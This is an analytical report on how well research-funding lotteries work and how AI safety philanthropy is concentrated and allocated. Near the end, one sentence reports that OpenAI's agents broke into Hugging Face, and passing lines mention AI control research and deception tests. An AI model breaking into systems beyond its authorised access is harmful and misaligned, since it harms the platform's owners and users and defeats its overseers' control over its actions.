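By early 2025, about a dozen funders had used a lottery for at least some of their grants, and others are joining them. Villum Fonden has used a lottery-first scheme in the last two rounds of a programme for unorthodox ideas, according to the Research on Research Institute's *'Lottery First' methods*. The neuroscientist Adrien Peyrache describes trying to introduce a lottery to a small Canadian sleep research programme in The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026).

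These funders have learned a fair amount about who applies, who wins and what applicants think of a draw, but much less about the resulting research. CoARA's *Assessment lotteries* (2026), a guide for funders, calls the effects of lotteries "largely unknown".

### How much does the draw decide?

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants partly by lottery since 2013. Each grant is worth NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000), and together the grants make up 2% of the council's spending. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. Applicants write six pages, and three panel members who don't see the applicants' names vote on whether the idea is viable and could transform its field. Every application with at least two yes votes gets a random number from a spreadsheet, and the council funds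 applications from the lowest number up until the money runs out.

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 116 | 24 | 45 | 38 | 34 | 60 | 77 | 394 |
| Rejected by the panel | 99 | 18 | 38 | 29 | 21 | 50 | 53 | 308 |
| Lost the draw | 14 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 30 |
| Won the draw | 3 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 15 | 56 |

Reviewers made 91% of the rejections. In 2016 and 2018 nobody lost the draw at all, so the panel in effect chose every winner.

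The Swiss National Science Foundation relies on chance even less, drawing lots only for applications near the funding line. Bieri, Roser and colleagues (2021) report in *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* that its panels used a draw for eight of 134 applications. Some panel members had reservations, which eased over time. Eight cases were too few for the foundation to learn much from comparing the winners' research with anyone else's.

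The council in New Zealand also surveyed its applicants, and 126 of 325 replied. Liu and colleagues found that 63% thought the draw an acceptable way to award Explorer Grants and 25% did not. Only 40% would accept one for other types of grant. Winners were more likely to reply than losers, and 78% of them approved, compared with 44% of those the panel had rejected. The 2019 applicants are a better guide, because 68% of them replied and they answered before they knew their results. Of the 50 who replied, 37 approved.

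In Gross and Bergstrom's contest model, applicants do less work when passing review wins them only a place in a draw. If the standard for entry stays the same, the work they put into writing falls in proportion to their chance of winning the draw. About 65% of the applications in the draw won, so the model predicts that applicants would do about a third less work than if passing review had guaranteed a grant. In the survey, three-quarters of respondents said the draw made no difference to the time they spent, 16% said they spent less and 5% said they spent more, which suggests a much smaller reduction.

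This is weak evidence against the prediction, because applicants had to guess how long they would have spent without a draw and could not know the odds in advance. Liu and colleagues think applicants kept working because they still had to convince a panel. They think lotteries may save writing time only where there is little or no review.

The draw also created a small randomised experiment, because chance alone decided which of the applications that passed the panel were funded. According to a summary by Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre (HERC), the resulting paper, *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). These intervals are too wide to show whether the grants helped. The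 experiment also can't show how a lottery compares with peer review, because it has no group of projects that reviewers chose in the usual way.

### A jury and a lottery drum

The Volkswagen Foundation came closer to comparing the two methods. Its programme Experiment! funded 183 risky projects between 2013 and 2021 with up to €120,000 each, and it added a draw in 2017. Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, an article for the foundation, describes how each round then worked:

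1. Foundation staff cut the applications to a shortlist of 80 to 120.
2. Two jurors with relevant expertise checked whether each shortlisted proposal deserved funding.
3. The jury chose the best 15 to 20.
4. All the eligible proposals, including the jury's choices, went into a drum, and the foundation drew the same number again.

The drawn projects were therefore a random sample of the proposals the jury had chosen from. According to the foundation, 60% of both the drawn and the jury-selected projects led to publications, and the two groups did not differ in patent applications. Ulrike Bischler, who ran the programme, concludes that the foundation gained diversity without lowering quality.

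The sample is too small to support that conclusion firmly. Even if the 183 projects were split evenly between the two groups, chance could hide a true difference of about 14 percentage points. A correlation as weak as the one between scores and citations in Wang's conference data would produce a difference of only about seven points here. The result is therefore consistent with a jury that had no useful information and with one that had as much as Wang's reviewers. Whether a project published anything is also a crude measure, since one minor paper counts as much as a breakthrough.

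The pool was also far from a random sample of ideas. More than 5,000 researchers applied over eight rounds, or over 600 a round on average, so staff usually removed at least four-fifths of the applications before the draw. Any bias against unfamiliar work in that screening would affect both groups.

Women submitted one in six successful proposals before 2017 and one in four afterwards, about the same as their share of applicants. Knoke attributes the rise to early-career researchers, who did better in the draw and include more women. But women's participation also grew in the last rounds, so the draw may not explain the whole change.

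### Before and after the switch

Most other evidence compares a funder before and after it introduced a lottery. Such a comparison can show that something changed, but the cause could be other reforms, wider trends or the luck of one draw.

The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, began using a lottery for its Small Research Grants in 2022. The grants are worth up to £10,000. Fellows of the academy check each application against a quality threshold, about 60% pass, and a draw picks the winners from those. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) gives the first three years' results:

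| Share of the total | Applications before | Applications after | Awards before | Awards after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% | 19% | 11% | 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% | 4% | 2% | 3% |

Most of the change seems to come from more Asian and Asian British researchers applying, rather than from fairer selection. Before the switch, their share of awards was about 85% of their share of applications. At the same ratio, the increase in their applications alone would have raised their share of awards to 16%. It rose to 17%, and the figures are rounded, so the draw itself may have contributed almost nothing.

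The switch probably attracted more applicants. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, compared the trend in the small grants scheme with trends in two of the academy's fellowship schemes. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that the schemes share. They found about 500 extra applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. Another change in the small grants scheme alone could still explain the increase.

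The British Academy's scheme received about 600 applications a round before the switch and over 1,200 in the 2025–26 round, of which 19% succeeded. The total time applicants spent would therefore have fallen only if each application took less than half as long as before. However, the share passing the quality threshold stayed at about 60% during the first three years, which gives no sign of an influx of weak applicants, provided the Fellows kept to the same standard.

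Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) provides the best illustration of how luck can mislead a funder. In 2023 it merged two schemes into one called Pushing the Frontiers, in which panels fund the top tier of proposals and others are drawn by lot from the next tier. NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) compares 605 applications from before the change with 605 from after. The gap in success rates between white applicants and those of other ethnicities fell from about 16 percentage points to about nine.

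NERC then calculated what other draws could have produced from the same proposals. A typical draw would have left a gap of about 12 points, so about three of the seven points came from the luck of the actual draws. The remaining four could reflect the average effect of drawing lots, other changes to the scheme, or chance, since the overall difference between the two periods was not statistically significant. Even a draw among all fundable proposals could have done little to close the gaps, because reviewers had already decided which proposals were fundable.

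### A draw before the proposals

The most detailed evaluation is *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, which studies the Freiraum programme at a German foundation for innovation in university teaching. Freiraum funds teaching projects, not research. In 2022, its first year, the foundation took the first 600 full proposals submitted and sent them to review. In the next two years, applicants first submitted an expression of interest of up to 1,500 characters, and a lottery decided who could write a full proposal.

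| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How applicants got to review | First come, first served | Lottery | Lottery |
| Initial applicants | 655 | 4,918 | 6,033 |
| Applicants drawn | | 534 | 500 |
| Applicants funded | 234 | 174 | 152 |
| Women among applicants | 40.8% | 44.7% | 45.1% |
| Women among those funded | 38.0% | 46.6% | 47.4% |

Women's share of applicants rose by about 10% relative to 2022, and their share of awards by about 23%. In 2022, applicants had to race to submit a full proposal, which may deter people with little spare time more than an ordinary deadline would. These increases therefore don't show how the lottery compares with standard peer review.

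The rise in awards is also uncertain. The researchers tested only for an increase and got *p*-values of 0.047 and 0.043. Testing for a change in either direction would roughly double these values, putting both above the usual 0.05 threshold. A fair draw does not favour women, so it cannot explain why their share of awards rose more than their share of applicants. That extra rise must come from luck, from who completed a proposal, or from the review, which also changed. Each proposal had one expert and one student reviewer in 2022, but two experts and one student afterwards.

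The foundation's scheme cost everyone involved an estimated €4.19 million in 2024, or 8.4% of the €50 million available. Single-stage review would have cost an estimated €13.13 million, so the scheme saved about 68%. Both estimates are based on surveys about working time, valued at €40 an hour. A full proposal took an applicant and their collaborators about 72 hours, compared with about 11 for an expression of interest.

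Single-stage review never took place, so the estimate of how much time it would have taken depends on how many people would have written full proposals. The researchers used applicants' own ratings of how likely they would have been to write one, which imply roughly 4,300 proposals for about 150 grants. Many people might have decided not to apply at those odds. The estimate of time per proposal comes from just 81 people, all of whom had already won the draw and had about a 30% chance of funding.

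The same averages suggest that the expressions of interest cost about €2.6 million, more than half of the scheme's total. A funder could save much of that by asking for less before the draw. The savings also depend on when the draw is held. Funders who had pioneered lotteries called the savings "negligible" in Times Higher Education's *Reputation risks of lotteries for research grants inhibit funders* (2021). Most partial lotteries at the time came after review, when applicants had already written their proposals.

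Among applicants, 49.6% preferred the lottery-first scheme and 47.8% preferred conventional review. They liked the lottery-first scheme's smaller workload, but most expected conventional review to be fairer and to select better projects. Reviewers said the proposals were about as good as they had expected, but the researchers could not check this because they were not allowed to read the proposals.

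### Has any trial measured exploration?

Some funders hope that lotteries will increase the variety of research topics and methods, although fairness is the strongest motive (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2024, *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*). But none of these evaluations measured how novel the topics were, how far they were from earlier work, or whether they later led to breakthroughs.

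| Programme | What the evaluation measured | Closest it came to exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer Grants | Publications, citations, media attention, applicants' views | The panel judged whether ideas could transform a field, but before the draw |
| Experiment! | Publications, patent applications, who won | 84% of grantees surveyed said the procedure encourages risky applications |
| British Academy | Who applied and who won | More varied universities among the winners |
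| Swiss fellowships | How often panels drew lots | Nothing |
| Pushing the Frontiers | Success rates by age, sex, ethnicity and disability | Nothing |
| Freiraum | Women's share, costs, satisfaction | Nothing |

Thomas and colleagues suggest that a wider pool of applicants could bring a greater "diversity of ideas", though new applicants may also propose familiar topics. In Sakamoto's model, newcomers help a lottery only if they start far from existing work, and a funder cannot tell that from their ethnicity or university.

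Funders could measure novelty using the proposals they already have. They could count new keyword pairs, as Boudreau and colleagues did, in both funded and rejected proposals. The Volkswagen Foundation could use this count to check whether the projects its jury chose were less novel than those drawn by lottery.

A full comparison of lotteries with peer review would need to randomise the selection rule as well as the winners. A funder could split its eligible proposals at random into two groups before any review, let a panel choose from one and draw lots in the other, and follow the funded projects from both. A correlation of 0.1 would give the panel an advantage of 0.14 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that advantage, the funder would need about 800 grants in each group, which would take the British Academy more than six years at 244 awards a year. If breakthroughs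 came from 1% of projects under one rule and 2% under the other, detecting the difference would take about 2,300 grants in each group.

Even this trial could not measure two of the effects in the models. Applicants would write their proposals without knowing which rule would apply, so the trial could not show whether a lottery leads them to propose riskier work. To test that, the funder would have to assign whole funding calls to one rule or the other and announce it in advance. The second effect is the way projects chosen by lottery guide later reviewers in Avin's simulation. To test that, funders would have to assign entire fields to different rules for many years.

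## Who funds AI safety research, and how do they choose?

Governments and foundations that support many fields have run most of the funding lotteries so far. AI safety research, which aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, relies heavily on a small group of private donors. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main ones as of 1 November 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

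| Funder | What it is | Expected giving in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker for Tuna, Moskovitz and other donors | $1,000 million | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $250 million | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | $200 million | 18 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $100 million | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund for work in Europe and Asia | $100 million | 12 |
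| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $64 million | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | New pooled fund with part-time evaluators | $45 million | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent gaps | $40 million | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $20 million | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes small grants | $11 million | 1 |
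| GTR AI Safety Fund | German fund for individuals and new organisations | $10 million | 2 |
| Manifund | Platform where donors choose among public proposals | $8 million | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $4 million | 1 |

### How concentrated is the money?

The sums in the table add up to about $1.85 billion. Coefficient Giving accounts for 54% of the money and also for 54% of the staff. A common measure of concentration, the Herfindahl index, adds up the squares of the funders' shares *s*:

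*H* = *s₁*² + *s₂*² + … + *s₁₃*²

*H*, the chance that two dollars picked at random come from the same funder, is 0.33 here. Dividing 1 by *H* gives about 3, so the money is as concentrated as if three equal-sized funders had provided all of it. In the bulletin's figures for 2025, which have a gap for Astralis, Coefficient Giving has a 72% share, and the concentration is equivalent to only 1.8 equal-sized funders.

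Much of that change depends on the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate, and by November the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants. Without the foundation, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%, and funding would be as concentrated as if it came from 2.4 equal funders.

Several other figures are rough. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion consists of commitments, some covering several years. Longview's figure is a target from a hiring page it has since removed. The totals for Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund include other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) finds that about $29 million of the fund's $34 million went to AI that year. Some money is counted twice because funders also give to one another.

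Separate funders may also share a donor. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Adding these sums to Coefficient Giving's raises its share only from 54% to 56%. But he is providing nearly half the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and that fund looks like an independent alternative, although different people choose its grants.

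The table leaves out government programmes. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has announced the first 60 awards from its Alignment Project, which has £27 million from the government, foundations and companies. In the United States, two agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, are offering university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work. The table also leaves out gifts in kind, such as the computing time that the chip maker NVIDIA has promised British researchers, valued at $250 million over five years.

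The table's biggest omission is probably what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Including it would make Coefficient Giving's share smaller. But for researchers who want to work outside the companies, the table as it stands is a better guide to where they can get money.

### How does Coefficient Giving choose?

Most of the money in the table goes to grants that do not start with an application. The six funders that Manifund lists as taking general applications expect to give $142 million, or 8% of the total. The OpenAI Foundation does not take applications for AI safety work, Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic does not answer most of the proposals it gets. Coefficient Giving runs some open calls, but its staff usually find grantees themselves.

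Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* sets out the usual stages:

1. A staff member, called the investigator, identifies a promising person or organisation, has a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues.
2. If they agree, the investigator studies the project in depth. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time.
3. The investigator writes a longer case for the grant, and senior staff decide whether to approve it.
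4. A partner organisation carries out legal checks and pays. More than 99.5% of the grants that staff approve get this far.
5. The investigator may check on progress, often every six months, and investigates again if the grantee seeks a renewal.

Some senior staff can also spend a small pool of money without the standard approval. This process is closer to ARPA-E's, where programme directors choose projects, than to an NIH panel. The investigator judges whether one project is good enough, and nobody has to score a batch of competing proposals or draw a funding line through a ranking.

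Coefficient Giving now involves fewer people in each grant decision to save staff time, which is the main limit on how much it can do. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking explains that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. The Australian panels that Graves and colleagues studied had seven to 13 members. A single team's judgement can therefore matter a great deal. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page for trainees in the MATS research training programme, puts the technical safety team's 2025 grants at more than $150 million, about as much as the bulletin records for all the other funders combined that year.

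When Coefficient Giving does invite applications, it can keep the first step short. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy asked for a 300-word expression of interest and promised to reply within about two weeks. Only the applicants it then invited had to write a full proposal. It told some others to revise their first submission and try again, and Coefficient Giving (2025) kept the form open for three extra months so they could.

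### How large have single grants become?

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Manifund's higher total for 2025, $409 million, comes from the public grant lists of two funds with a somewhat different scope.

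The largest of its AI safety grants is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and it wants to automate part of the research. The grant is larger than the total that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons and the Tactical Opportunities Fund expect to give in 2026.

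Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on successful hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation, although large or complex grants usually take four to six months to investigate. The base includes a small budget that Resolution can pass on to other researchers of its choosing.

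Other recent grants are also large. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three years. Twelve days after first talking to Coefficient Giving, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received an initial $10 million to set up an institute.

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives three sizes of grant:

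| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Test an idea and build a team over 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launch and expand an organisation over 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | Start with an outstanding team, or expand one with a strong record |

Promising candidates submit a proposal and then pitch to staff in a short meeting, though the strongest may skip the proposal. Software removes submissions that are not about catastrophic risks from AI or that appear to be AI-generated. Founders can ask for more money as soon as their work is going well, so a small first grant can serve as a trial. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* adds that the funder will use talent scouts and pay a bounty for successful referrals. Scouts and referrals may reach people the staff don't know, but the same staff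 make the final choice.

### What happens when several people choose separately?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides the choice among several people called recommenders (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). Each recommender estimates how much good the first dollars given to each applicant would do and how quickly the benefit of further dollars falls, which economists call a marginal utility function. The donor makes similar estimates for each recommender to show how much to rely on that person's judgement. Software then simulates what would happen if the donor delegated money to different recommenders, and the donor can adjust the final amounts.

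A simplified, invented example shows how this differs from averaging. Two recommenders each direct $100,000, and three projects each need $100,000. The numbers are the recommenders' ratings.

| Project | First recommender | Second recommender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| R | 0 | 8 | 4 |

The recommenders fund P and R when they choose separately, whereas a panel that averaged their ratings would fund Q and P. The fund deliberately favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, but also includes a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's estimates.

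In 2025, twelve recommenders worked in three tracks, with six people on the main track and three each on the fairness and freedom tracks. Of the 88 recommended grants, 30 got all their money from one track and none from the other two or the simulated recommender. This suggests that opinions often differed, although some tracks may have given nothing only because another had already met a project's needs. The process resembles the golden tickets that did poorly in Wang's data on conference papers, but the comparison is imperfect because recommenders discuss applications, revise their estimates and decide how much money each project should get.

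Even when a fund uses many recommenders, some can have more influence than others. The fund expected the freedom track to direct $2 million to $4 million in 2026, but the track directed $31 million, about half the total. The company that runs the process also has some control. Its chief executive said it did not process some applications that evaluators had recommended for funding.

Before a round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund makes faster, early grants through about 40 "speculators", who each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. According to the fund, such a grant guarantees that an application is eligible for the next full round, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. One enthusiastic speculator can therefore get a project considered. The recommenders change from round to round, so a rejected applicant may face different ones next time.

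Lightcone Commons uses a similar process with 15 evaluators and aims to hold a round every month. It also gives some people budgets for immediate grants.

### How does regranting work?

The speculators' budgets are a form of regranting, in which a funder gives several individuals money to grant at their own discretion. Manifund runs a smaller version in which AI safety experts each get an independent budget, and it checks their recommendations and pays out the money. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 22 regrantors, who have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000 per grant. In the cycle from spring 2025 to spring 2026, they gave $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget, about a tenth of what the speculators have.

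The main argument for regranting is that many people each know of a few good opportunities that a central office would miss. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) also argues that regranting is easier to expand than a foundation, which has to hire, train and manage professional grantmakers. The funder can give more money to regrantors whose earlier grants went well. *Manifund 2025 Regrants* compares this to technology founders investing the proceeds of a successful company in new ones. The comparison is weaker for safety research, because an investor eventually sees a company's price, while a regrantor may never learn whether a project made AI safer.

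Manifund still has to choose the regrantors. *Who we'd like as regrantors* lists good judgement, access to promising projects and energy as criteria, and proposes giving each regrantor $50,000 if Manifund can raise $2 million. That would fund 40 regrantors, who together would control about a thousandth of the money in the table.

Smaller funders also run open competitions, some of which fund few of their applicants. In 2026, grantmaking.ai, a new programme housed under Manifund, received 581 applications for $1 million. Its reviewers endorsed 91, and it funded 33. BlueDot Impact has made 1,276 grants, averaging about $7,000. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. When EA Funds (2026) launched the fund's successor, it argued that accepting applications from anyone would bring in projects nobody had thought to ask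 for.

### Will new money widen the field?

Donors may soon have far more to give, because Anthropic and OpenAI plan to list their shares on the stock market. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) reports that Anthropic will put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth $100 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their own shares, and about half of its employees take part in a donation-matching scheme. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI is worth about $130 billion, but its expected AI safety giving this year is only about 0.2% of that.

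*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies list. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would be $2 billion a year, more than the table's total, but nobody has promised that share. Anthropic has mentioned the effects of AI on jobs as one use for its fund, and much of its safety research will stay inside the company.

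The new money could make funding less concentrated. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* contrasts about 100 Anthropic donors with one donor, Moskovitz. If the Anthropic donors chose separately, an applicant rejected by one could apply to many others.

However, a hundred donors may not choose independently. Those who worked at the same company may know the same researchers and share views about which problems matter. Many will also want advice, which Longview and Coefficient Giving both offer to large donors. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving appointed a managing director to expand its advisory work. If most new donors follow the same few advisers, the number of donors will grow much faster than the number of people deciding what to fund.

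Their wealth would also rise and fall together, since it depends on the shares of two companies in the same industry. A fall in AI share prices could cut many safety budgets at once. Stan worries that outside scrutiny of AI companies would come to depend on what those companies are worth. Redwood Research provided such scrutiny when it helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The concern is mostly about the future, because Redwood's main funder still gets most of its money from Tuna and Moskovitz.

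Some funders are trying to protect their independence. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. When Coefficient Giving invests in AI companies with a charitable purpose, it normally donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so it has no financial interest in firms its policy grants could affect.

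## Do the models' conditions hold for AI safety funding?

None of the simulations represents AI safety funding. Avin had public science agencies in mind, and Sakamoto modelled a field of academic researchers. Applying their results to AI safety is therefore an inference, which holds only if the conditions that help a lottery in the simulations also exist there. Nobody has measured most of these conditions, and much of the evidence about them comes from people who give out the money or hope to receive it.

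### What did an earlier review find?

Max Daniel studied a broader version of the question during a summer research fellowship at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Daniel asked when people who try to do as much good as possible with their money should choose at random what to fund. The project took about 90 hours and included reading arguments for random choice in science funding, promotions, financial trading and parliaments. Daniel had suspected that these arguments might support some random funding, but concluded that they give very little guidance.

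One reason is that many of the arguments show a flaw in choosing the top-scoring option but don't show that a lottery would do better. Suppose reviewers score 100 proposals, and the one with the highest score has only a 5% chance of being the best. That is still better than the 1% chance of a proposal picked at random. The top score also tends to overstate the proposal's value, because luck helps a proposal come top, but that proposal is usually still the best bet. Other arguments appeal to fairness, which Daniel set aside to concentrate on expected value.

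In a review of publications on the subject, Daniel accepted that a lottery can beat some other methods, and thought the case was strongest for decisions like those a science agency makes. But the publications did not show that the benefit is common or large, and they gave no easy way to estimate it for a particular funder. The review does not cover how several funders' decisions affect one another, which matters a great deal in AI safety. It also predates Sakamoto's model and most of the evidence from real lotteries.

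### Is there much unexplored ground?

Avin's map has 200 possible projects for every researcher. Nobody has made a similar count for AI safety, but Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, thinks there is plenty left to do. Its *Project Tailwind* tells potential founders that there are "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by its staff, mentions many critical gaps for which the funder had received no good applications.

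Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at what was then Open Philanthropy, gave a less encouraging account. He said that when staff tried to find out what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised at how few excellent projects were ready to start.

Both accounts may be right, because a field can have many unexplored areas and few people offering to work on them. A real lottery, unlike the simulated one, could then run short of unfamiliar proposals. Favaloro's evidence also has a weakness, because the staff who looked for missed opportunities also judged them, so they would not have counted a good project that they failed to recognise.

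### Can funders recognise good unfamiliar work?

Lightcone Commons thinks there are very few reliable signs of a good grant, and even fewer that applicants cannot game. According to *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), jobs and funding in AI safety are biased against ambitious research. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, partly disagreed. He was glad that some ambitious projects had gone ahead. But he thought that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how AI models work internally, had probably been bad for the field overall because its researchers could have done something more useful.

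Avin's simulated reviewers know exactly what every familiar project is worth, but real grantmakers in AI safety may not. Interpretability is one of the field's most familiar topics. If experts still disagree about whether it was worth the effort, a short vision range is not the only problem.

This weakens the case for exploration as well as for selection by merit. In the model, a lucky draw helps mainly because it reveals good projects nearby, which reviewers can then fund. If funders can't tell that a project has succeeded, they pay for the exploration but get little benefit from what it finds.

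In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) is more optimistic and credits funders such as Coefficient Giving with a strong record of starting organisations and careers that would not otherwise have existed. Hazell worked at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years and knows the grants well, but a list of successes does not show how many good projects the same funders rejected.

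### Do topics run out, and do outsiders arrive?

In the simulation, repeating a finished project has no value. AI safety probably works differently, because the systems that researchers study keep changing. A test for deception in one AI model may need repeating on its successor, and the second result could matter as much as the first. Topics that have already been studied can therefore regain their value without any breakthrough in safety research.

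New AI models also create new topics, which helps explorers. But people in the field usually hear quickly about a new ability or kind of failure, so reviewers would see many of these topics, whereas they can't see most of the new hills on Avin's map. This condition looks weaker in AI safety than in Avin's model, although nobody has tested it.

The evidence on newcomers is mixed. People do enter AI safety from other fields, and some funders pay them to do so. According to Manifund's bulletin, BlueDot Impact offers up to $200,000 to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving transferred its own programme for career changers to BlueDot.

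However, where newcomers start on the map matters more than their previous careers. A physicist who takes the same introductory course as everyone else and applies to the same funder may propose much the same project. In Sakamoto's long-run results, a lottery did better than equal shares only when more than about a fifth of newcomers started at random places on the map. The share in AI safety could be above or below that.

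### Is there enough time to explore?

Avin's runs last 50 years, but many people in AI safety expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) much sooner than that. People attending a summit on existential risk, including leaders in AI safety, were surveyed about this in February 2026. In the 59 published answers, the median year by which it had an even chance of arriving was 2033, about seven years from now.

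The number of funding rounds may matter more than the number of years. Grants in the simulation last about five years, so 50 years allows ten in a row. Project Tailwind's smallest grants last nine to 18 months, so seven years could allow four to nine in a row, but only two to four grants of the next size up. In the earlier example with two grants a round, mixing merit with blind draws overtook merit alone in the fifth round. Seven years may therefore be long enough to explore with small, short grants, but probably not with large ones.

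An even chance of running out of time within seven years also differs from a fixed deadline. If the risk is constant, each year has about a 9% chance of being the last one that counts. The table applies this rate to the earlier example.

| Time available | Merit alone | Half merit, half blind draws |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly three rounds | 45 | 36 |
| Up to six one-year rounds, with an uncertain end | 46 | 53 |
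| Up to six two-year rounds, with an uncertain end | 41 | 44 |

The example is invented, and exploration would be the worse choice if the odds of a good find were lower. But it suggests that a short expected horizon alone is not a reason to stop exploring, because some of the value comes from the chance that the horizon turns out to be longer.

### What if the funder goes looking?

Avin's simulated funders work in what Avin calls "passive mode", choosing among the proposals researchers send them and never asking for a particular project. The main AI safety funders often solicit projects. Coefficient Giving closed a call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time finding people to fill gaps, even though this takes far more staff time per dollar, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Hazell describes recruiting founders as an ordinary part of grantmaking.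 At Lightcone Commons, evaluators can recommend any organisation in the world, whether or not it has applied.

Open calls can also steer researchers. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research sorted the requested topics into five groups, including model transparency and alternative approaches to reducing AI risk. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million, in collaboration with Macroscopic, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. It lists the kinds of project the funders want.

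An active funder can produce some of the exploration that a lottery would. It can choose a capable person and pay them to work on a neglected topic, instead of waiting for a random draw to select a proposal on it. This is probably the most important difference between AI safety funding and the simulation.

But staff can commission only the projects they have thought of, so their lists leave out the gaps they haven't noticed. Published lists may also narrow the field, because researchers who need money will learn to propose what is on them. The better a funder understands the field, the less it needs a lottery, but outsiders can't easily check how good that understanding is.

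### What do the models leave out?

The worst project on Avin's map is worth zero, but an AI safety project can do harm, for example by publishing a dangerous method or discrediting the field. Suppose a funder receives 20 unfamiliar proposals. One would do 40 units of good, one would do 40 units of harm, and the rest would achieve nothing. A lottery among all 20 would average zero units per grant. If reviewers can remove the harmful one, the average rises to 2.1, even if they can't tell the other 19 apart. A lottery in this field would therefore need a check for harm, but reviewers may find an unfamiliar project's potential harm as hard to judge as its merit.

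Doubts about whether a grant would do more good than harm are common. In 2026, the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process consulted nine outside organisations about grants whose good and bad effects were in dispute. According to Manifund, it asked them about 30 to 35 proposed grants, in a year when the main round recommended 115 grants.

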